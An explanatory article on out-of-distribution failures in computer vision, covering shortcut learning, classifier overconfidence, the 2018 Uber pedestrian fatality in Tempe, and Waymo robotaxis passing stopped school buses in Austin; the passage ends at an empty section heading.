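# Out-of-distribution failures of computer vision systems

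## What it means for an image to fall outside the training data

A computer vision system is software that describes what pictures or video show, such as by labeling a picture "cat", locating a pedestrian, or estimating the probability that a scan shows disease. Nearly all such systems now learn their task from a collection of example pictures. Researchers call a picture out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is unlike anything the collection covers, and systems can fail badly on such pictures. These failures matter most where a label leads directly to an action, as in a driverless car, and they are hard to foresee because the usual tests don't reveal them. The practical questions are how far people can prevent the failures by choosing the training pictures, and whether a running system can detect that a picture is unfamiliar. Both depend on how much of a model's behavior is determined by its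 training.

### Training lowers an average

The simplest vision system is an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers start with $n$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The classifier itself is a function $f$ with a large number of adjustable weights, often many millions. A loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how far the output for a picture $x$ is from the correct label $y$, and the training program changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the collection:

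$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls a classifier's average error on the training pictures the empirical risk. Developers want to lower the true risk, the average error over every picture the classifier will ever be given, but nobody can compute it. Lowering the empirical risk instead works well if the training collection is large and later pictures come from the same source. That source, called the training distribution, is the mix of situations, each with its frequency, that produced the training pictures.

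Before release, developers check the classifier on test pictures that they held back from training, usually a random portion of the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good result as a kind of contract about average performance on future pictures from the same distribution. The contract covers an average, and it covers one distribution only. In use there is a second distribution, and so a second risk:

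$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{train}}}\, L(f(x),y) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{deploy}}}\, L(f(x),y)$$

Both use the same function and the same loss. They differ only in how they weight situations, which is enough to make the first number small and the second large.

Suppose that snow-covered signs make up 1 in 100,000 of a road-sign classifier's training images, and that it gets all of them wrong, along with 5% of the other images. Its error rate on the training distribution is 0.99999 × 5% + 0.00001 × 100%, or 5.00095%. If it got every snowy sign right, the error rate would be 4.99995%, only 0.001 percentage points lower. A test set of 10,000 images from this distribution has about a 90% chance of containing no snowy signs, and random variation in which images are selected moves the measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage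 points either way, 200 times the effect of failing on every snowy sign.

In a northern town in winter, where a fifth of the signs carry snow, a classifier that misreads 5% of signs without snow and every sign with it has an error rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. Even if only one sign in 100,000 carries snow, a fleet of vehicles that reads ten million signs a day will misread a hundred of them because of it. The average error rate gives those hundred the same weight as any other hundred mistakes, however serious the consequences.

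Because snowy signs are so rare, they also have little influence on training. A collection of a million pictures would hold about ten of them, and they contribute a hundred-thousandth of the average error that the program is reducing, so getting them right lowers that average very little. A large network may also memorize those ten pictures without learning anything that helps it recognize an eleventh.

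A single gap of this size might be tolerable, but there are very many kinds of rare situation, known as the long tail, and together they are common. A thousand kinds that each appear in 1 of every 100,000 pictures would make up 1% of all pictures.

The snowy sign also shows that "outside the distribution" is a loose phrase. Every new photograph differs from the training images in its exact pixels, and the training distribution in the example does occasionally produce a snowy sign. How far an image falls outside the distribution is a matter of degree, which depends on whether similar images come up often enough in training to affect what the model learns.

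### Kinds of unfamiliar picture

In a covariate shift, the images look different but their correct labels stay the same. Fog or a new camera can cause this. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it formally as a change in the distribution of images $p(x)$ between training and use, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs sitting on grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", which is one of the labels the classifier was trained to assign.

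A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has no correct label for a fox. This is new-class shift, which papers usually call semantic shift: the picture belongs to a category that had zero probability in training. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, for any change in the relation between pictures and their correct labels, but the narrower sense is the usual one in work on detecting unfamiliar images. Under a covariate shift, the classifier should still give the correct label, but when the class is new, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, it should make no prediction at all, since every label it could give is wrong. The two shifts can also occur together, as with a fox in fog, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent ways a picture can differ from the training data.

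A cow on a beach fits the formal definition of covariate shift, because the label "cow" remains correct. The training set may contain thousands of cows and thousands of beaches but no cow on a beach, and a developer who checked objects and backgrounds separately would find nothing missing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses this case as its example of an object that classifiers get wrong in an unexpected place. Rare combinations of familiar things are also the hardest gaps to close by collecting more images, because the number of combinations multiplies with each factor. A hundred kinds of object, a hundred backgrounds, twenty kinds of lighting and ten viewpoints give two million combinations, and a collection of a million pictures cannot contain an example of each.

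### Many rules fit the same pictures

Training constrains a classifier's outputs on the training pictures and, loosely, on pictures close to them. Elsewhere the data leave the answer open, and this has nothing to do with neural networks in particular. Let $f$ be any function of one variable that passes through $n$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and add to it the term

$$c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

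The added term is zero at every training point, so the new function fits the data exactly as well as the old one. At any other point, we can give the new function any value by choosing $c$. The training points therefore can't be used to tell which of these functions, if any, is the right one.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task perfectly: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also get a perfect score on a test set with the same arrangement, so such a test can't reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, the network's accuracy fell to that of random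 guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

Position was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Grass can be a shortcut for recognizing cows. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a rule that detects grass labels most of those images correctly but fails on images of cows on a beach.

D'Amour and colleagues separate two ways in which a shortcut can get in. Sometimes the shortcut holds information that the object itself lacks, as with skin-lesion classifiers that came to rely on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious moles. There the rule with the lowest average error on the training distribution has to use the ink, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen it. In other cases the object alone is enough to settle the label, and the training pictures simply fail to separate the intended rule from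 its rivals. Which rule comes out then depends on other things. Geirhos and colleagues list the network's architecture, the loss and the training procedure alongside the data. (A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could not have fallen for the star-and-moon shortcut.)

How well a model handles images outside its training data can depend partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. On the ordinary test set they performed nearly the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7%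 and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so one copy could easily score 17% and another 22%. A copy's score on the ordinary test set barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures.

The team also tried ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Pairs of copies gave different labels to 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet test pictures from the matching classes. This result is weaker than it looks, because the copies were right on only about 26% of ObjectNet, and two classifiers that are both wrong will often choose different labels when there are hundreds to choose from. The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied by only 0.2 points. The pixelation result is still hard to explain away, and it held at a larger scale. A much larger model, first trained on 300 million pictures, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated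 set, a great improvement, but the standard deviation across its retrained copies was still 0.8 points there, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

### Coverage and curation

If the data don't determine the answer, one remedy is to change the data. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the situations that arise when a system is used. Curation is choosing which situations to include in the training or test data, whether people select each picture or set a rule that selects them automatically.

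Unintended curation can lower a dataset's coverage. Tamang and colleagues give the example of people who compile a set of handwritten characters and discard the illegible ones. Characters that are more often illegible than others end up underrepresented compared with real handwriting.

Curation changes how much each kind of picture counts toward the average error. If the developers of the road-sign classifier photograph snowy signs until these make up 1 in 100 training pictures, failing on all of them adds a full percentage point to the training error instead of a thousandth of one, so training pushes the classifier harder to get them right. A separate test set of 400 snowy signs would expose the failure at once, while a random test set of 10,000 would most likely miss it. Curation can also remove shortcuts, as a few hundred stars in the moons' corners would have done by making the position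 rule wrong on the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues find that shortcut opportunities persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. If the new images also show cows on grass, a model can still use grass to identify cows. Curating images to fill gaps can introduce new shortcuts. For example, if most of the added snowy signs are stop signs, snow becomes a cue for "stop". Curation also requires developers to think of conditions such as snow in the first place. They can list only the situations they expect, and because even a few ordinary ingredients have two million combinations, the list will be incomplete.

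### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

A classifier often fails to assign low confidence to a kind of image that was absent from its training data, partly because of how it computes its probabilities.

For each class $k$ the network computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, which is higher the more the picture's features favour that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

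$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator sums over only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 100%. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it may not match how often the classifier is right.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. Suppose that training has made pointed triangular shapes count in favour of "cat", because ears of that shape separated the cats in the training images from most of the dogs. The aeroplane's tail fin has a similar shape, and the logits come out at 6 for cat and 1 for dog. Since $e^6$ is about 403.4 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the confidence in "cat" is 403.4 / 406.1, or 99.3%. This figure depends only on the gap of 5 between the logits. Logits of −20 and −25 would give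 the same confidence, although values that low might reasonably be taken as a sign that the picture resembles neither animal. As Li and colleagues argue, training a network only to tell two classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from everything else.

The exponential makes this worse, because a gap of 1 between two logits gives 73% confidence, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the false confidence they measured to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its predicted digit was 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so researchers can use a classifier's outputs to build OOD scores,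 which are numbers meant to separate the two.

ReLU networks, a very common family, are built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Scaling an input moves it outward in a straight line, so it eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and, barring exact ties, one rises faster than the rest. Softmax converts the widening gap into a confidence ever closer to 100%.

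Images, however, cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but their experiments suggest that the limit on pixel values does little to prevent overconfidence. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, and the network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Its average confidence was also 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, compared with 95% on the CIFAR-10 test images.

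Another version of the network, trained to give low confidence on noise, was only 26% confident on house numbers, down from its earlier level, but its confidence on photographs from a hundred other everyday classes stayed at 76%. So this training helped with pictures that look quite unlike the training set, but not with those that resemble it.

Later work changed the architecture instead. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks with a layer-normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. It proves that a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound however far the input lies from the training data. Without that step, some training sets make the outputs of a broad class of networks grow without limit. Layer normalisation therefore removes the unbounded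 growth behind Hein's theorem, at least in this idealised setting, but it does not make the confidence trustworthy. Bounded logits, such as 6 for cat and 1 for aeroplane, can still confidently label an aeroplane as a cat.

### Perception, prediction and planning

A classifier's mistake ends with a wrong label, but in a car there are more steps between the image and any harm. An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a human, and it has three tasks. Perception determines what objects are around the vehicle, where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction estimates where they will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

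Suppose that a mattress slides off the roof of the car in front and the ADS drives into it. Perception may have failed, if the software labelled the mattress as a plastic bag or did not detect it. Or perception may have been correct, but the prediction software assumed that an object on a roof stays there. Or both may have been correct, but the planner braked too late, perhaps because its developers had set it to avoid hard braking with traffic behind. The collision looks the same from outside in all three cases, but better training images of mattresses would have helped the vision system only in the first. Prediction and planning software often learns from data too, and can have gaps of its own.

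Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If perception misclassifies a person pushing a bicycle as a parked bicycle, the prediction that it will stay put is reasonable given that error. The fault is even harder to locate in an ADS that uses one large network for all three stages.

Road incidents mix these errors, and the public record seldom contains enough detail to separate them fully. Companies rarely disclose which images they used to train their vehicles' models, so calling a crash out-of-distribution is an inference from how the vehicle behaved and how unusual the scene was. The inference is stronger when investigators have published the software's log of what it detected.

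## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Such a log is public for one fatal crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own ADS on the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

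The SUV was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg started crossing from the median, on the SUV's left, 380 feet short of the nearest crosswalk. She had to cross two left-turn lanes and the left through lane to reach the SUV's lane.

The ADS monitored the road with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if it could not identify the object, "other".

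### What the system logged

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned | Predicted path | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Starts again without tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No response |
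| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Loses the history at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Starts again without tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Finds the steering plan impossible; holds back braking for 1 second |
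| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The SUV had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

The log lists lidar as the source of every classification after the first. In the video from the ADS's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The classifier that failed was therefore working mainly from laser measurements, not photographs, although, like an image classifier, it had to assign each object to one of a short list of classes.

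### How a change of class erased her path

The ADS predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's way.

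Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction or speed, so after most changes the software first predicted that Herzberg was standing still. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software had a few positions to use, but it combined them with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, alongside the SUV. As the class kept changing, the software alternated between these two predictions for over three seconds, and neither had her entering the SUV's lane. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, likewise attribute the missing collision warning to the loss of path information at each change.

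A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that the pedestrian's actual path was easy to extrapolate. She was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, when she was just entering the left through lane, so she was moving at a little under 6 feet per second. The SUV's lane began 13.6 feet farther on. At a steady pace she would reach it about 2.4 seconds later, or 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first records her partly in that lane. The software could have predicted this from two positions and an assumption of constant speed, however it classified her. At 3.9 seconds the SUV was still 243 feet away and could have stopped in that distance with a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s², less than 40% of the hardest braking its design permitted.

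Because the ADS assumed she was standing still, it also planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer to the right of her, the side she was walking toward. Three tenths of a second later there was no room left to pass, and the ADS registered an emergency.

Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. The first response was "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the ADS did not brake while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. If the danger remained, the ADS would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. In Tempe, the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

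At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 73 feet away and needed about 87 feet to stop at its braking limit, so it could no longer avoid the crash within that limit. Braking could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 if it had reached the limit immediately, but the cap on how fast braking could build up would have removed much of that benefit. The pause made the crash worse, but ordinary braking would have saved Herzberg only if it had started before the pause.

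### A gap in the design, and perhaps in the data

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had no rule for predicting that they would cross. People had specified which goals each class could have and omitted crossing outside a crosswalk, so more training examples of pedestrians would not have added it.

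Accounts differ on whether the system could recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could do so only near a crosswalk, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still describes the car as not programmed to classify a jaywalker. One passage in the NTSB report can be read that way, but the report's analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians and lacked only a jaywalking goal to assign to them. The report adds that the software might predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. This more detailed account is more convincing, and it implies two separate failures. The classifier never settled on "pedestrian", and the prediction software had no crossing goal to fall back on. If the classifier had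 worked, the software might have predicted the crossing even without that goal.

The report does not explain why the classifier failed, beyond calling object identification a challenging task for any ADS. It gives no details of the training data, such as how many people walking with bicycles it included, or how many of those were away from crosswalks or out at night. Ryan et al. describe the detection, classification and path-prediction components as learned, so a gap in the training data is a possible cause. A person side-on behind a bicycle, in the middle of a traffic lane at night, is a rare combination of familiar things, like the cow on the beach. A classifier that had not learned a consistent label for such a shape might also switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", as this one did.

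Distance may explain some of the switching. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the agency's preliminary findings, notes that software commonly labels an object as unknown when first detecting it from far away. But Uber's software changed Herzberg's class from "bicycle" back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was less than 100 feet away.

Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that simulated pedestrians. Its vehicles had driven this test route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's recordings therefore probably included people crossing between intersections, but the report doesn't state whether engineers used those recordings for training. The claim that Herzberg was out-of-distribution for the classifier is therefore an inference. The missing goal, however,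 is documented, and Uber knew that its vehicles encountered jaywalkers.

### The probable cause, and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

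The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

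Uber cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one about five months before the crash. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team but no operational safety manager or formal safety plan.

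Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The Los Angeles Times, in *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), reported that this was to stop the car from slowing erratically. The final report gives different reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, got similar results in a track test, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

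The commentary *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* argues that the true failure lay in the safety driving, meaning both the operator's conduct and Uber's management of its operators. That view is reasonable for a test program, which exists to find faults in unfinished software while people guard against the consequences. But the software's failure is no less serious. The NTSB observed that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, and a vehicle with nobody at the wheel doesn't have even a poor monitor.

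Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each vehicle. A camera system now alerted the operator and a supervisor when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. In the ADS, Uber made several changes:

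- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- Pedestrians could have the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Action suppression was gone, and the ADS would brake hard even if it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- Braking could build up four times as fast.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and predicted that she would cross the SUV's path. The SUV would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, which Uber said would have prevented the crash.

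Uber ran this simulation itself, on the case that had prompted many of the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians. If the result is right, though, the sensors had recorded enough to identify her, and the fault lay in how the old software interpreted the data. Uber did not say whether the improvement came from new training data, new rules or both.

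### Braking for objects the software cannot identify

The old ADS ignored an unidentified object unless it was already in the SUV's path. If it had slowed for every unidentified object on the roadway, it would have begun slowing 5.2 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was more than 300 feet from the point of collision.

A rule to brake for objects classified as "other" would still have been unreliable. When the class changed to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the rule would have released the brakes, then applied and released them again as the class kept switching. A more reliable design tracks every solid object regardless of class and slows when the object's motion could bring it into the car's lane. It can use the class to refine its prediction of the object's path, but it doesn't need the class to make one.

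A later crash shows the value of this. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, whose software lost track of her during the impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) records that the software then classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. Yet *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) calculates that the robotaxi would have had just enough room to stop if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

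Such a design would also make the car brake for things that pose no danger. If most distant objects are first classified as "unknown", a car that slows for all of them will slow constantly, including for shrubs on the median and people waiting to cross. Plastic bags and steam can trigger a stop even if the car responds only to objects in its own lane. Each sudden stop risks a rear-end collision and may injure passengers. Uber said it used action suppression because of false alarms, but the NTSB's reports don't show how often they occurred. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The reports don't show how many of these collisions, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

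Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many unnecessary stops. The Tempe route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. At an illustrative rate of one false emergency stop every 100 miles, there would have been 5,600 of them. Responding early makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the car can slow gently and speed up again once the object proves harmless, whereas a car that waits until a hazard is confirmed can only brake hard.

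After removing action suppression, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But its vehicles were then driving at no more than 25 mph, and braking distance at that speed is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph. At low speed the software can wait longer for a clear identification and still stop in time, so Uber's result doesn't show how often the same design would have braked needlessly on the road in Tempe.

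## Waymo and school buses in Austin, 2025–2026: data collected on purpose

In all 50 US states, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side, is extended. During the 2025–26 school year, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. Waymo reported no collisions from these incidents, but The Independent noted that children were visible in seven of the videos of the incidents.

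Stopped school buses are far more common than people wheeling bicycles across dark roads. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by the summer of 2025, so it had presumably encountered many stopped buses. The Austin school district also lent buses to Waymo to record in a parking lot, but the violations continued afterwards. How much we can learn from this about collecting data on purpose depends on what was going wrong in the cars.

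### From the first reports to the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls in the United States. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dated the first known event to September 22, 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, steered around the front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast the video, and on October 17 NHTSA opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). This was probably a separate event from the first, since the first car only slowed while this one stopped, and Waymo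 found the first event through its own monitoring.

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where all 519 of the Austin Independent School District's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo declined (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

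The five violations are limited evidence against the update because Waymo installed it gradually between November 5 and November 17, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The violation on December 1 is stronger evidence. Every car had the update by then, and the district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

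On November 24 Tanya Topka, who directed defect investigations at NHTSA, had asked Waymo whether it would pause service during those hours and whether it would file a recall for the fix. Her email is public as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 and filed it five days later. The recall was the formal record of the November update and contained no new software, so the two were a single failed repair, though several accounts count them separately.

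### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If the software classifies a car as blocking one, the car moves. The rule makes sense when a car and a bus meet head-on on a narrow street, and it had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a software version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September. This version sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo did not publish the predictions, but presumably the software sometimes predicted that the bus would pull away when it was going to stay.

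In these cases the car must have recognized the bus well enough to yield to it, so more pictures of buses would not have fixed the fault. Perception worked, but the new prediction method produced a false reason to move, and the planner gave that reason more weight than the duty to wait. The November update fixed the planner so that a car would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out.

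"Out-of-distribution" is a doubtful description of this failure, because the buses and the streets were the same in September as in August. The change was in the information that one part of the software passed to another. Waymo has not described how it tuned the rule about blocking, but if its engineers used the old predictions, the new ones may have been unfamiliar input for that rule, even though the scene in front of the cameras was familiar. Replaying recordings of earlier bus stops through the new version would have been a natural way to catch the problem.

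Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the cause Waymo filed does not match the videos. In many of them the car never visibly slows, and in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, similarly said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. Stopping briefly and then going fits the fault Waymo filed, but a car that never slows probably has another problem, such as failing to detect the signals in time.

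The dates also suggest that some violations may have had another cause. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. If any of the nine happened before that release, the new prediction method cannot have caused it. Waymo also attributed only 12 citations to the filed fault, all between September 25 and November 14, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. Delay may explain part of that gap, because the district's police review each video before they mail a citation.

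### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for testing. He supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and his staff followed Waymo's instructions for four hours. He described the session as a further test of the software. Waymo called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

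A session like this is a good way to record what buses look like. The staff can turn each bus's lights on and off and extend and retract its stop arm while a car records it from many distances and angles, and they know the correct label for every frame. Traffic rarely provides matching images of the same bus with its signals on and off. On the road, a bus with its signals on usually also has stopped cars around it, and a network could learn to rely on the cars, as the classifiers in earlier examples relied on grass to find cows. That shortcut would fail in training on images of a bus with its lights on in an empty lot.

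The empty lot also leaves out most of what happens at a real stop. A bus in traffic slows, pulls over, opens its door, takes on children and moves off again. Other drivers may or may not wait for it, and a parent may be crossing from the far side. Software that predicts movement can learn little from a parked bus about how long a loading bus will stay. The fault Waymo filed also arises only if the software determines that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If no vehicle in the lot is trying to go anywhere, that may never happen, so a car could pass every test there and still make the mistake on the street.

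Waymo's cars passed school buses again on December 11, 13 and 19. Hafezizadeh called it unfortunate that two or three violations followed the session. These violations are very weak evidence about whether the recordings were useful, because recordings have to be labelled, used in training and tested before they can change how a fleet drives. In mid-January Waymo was still "reviewing these learnings", so the software on the road in December may not have used any data from the parking lot.

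### The question a car asked on January 12

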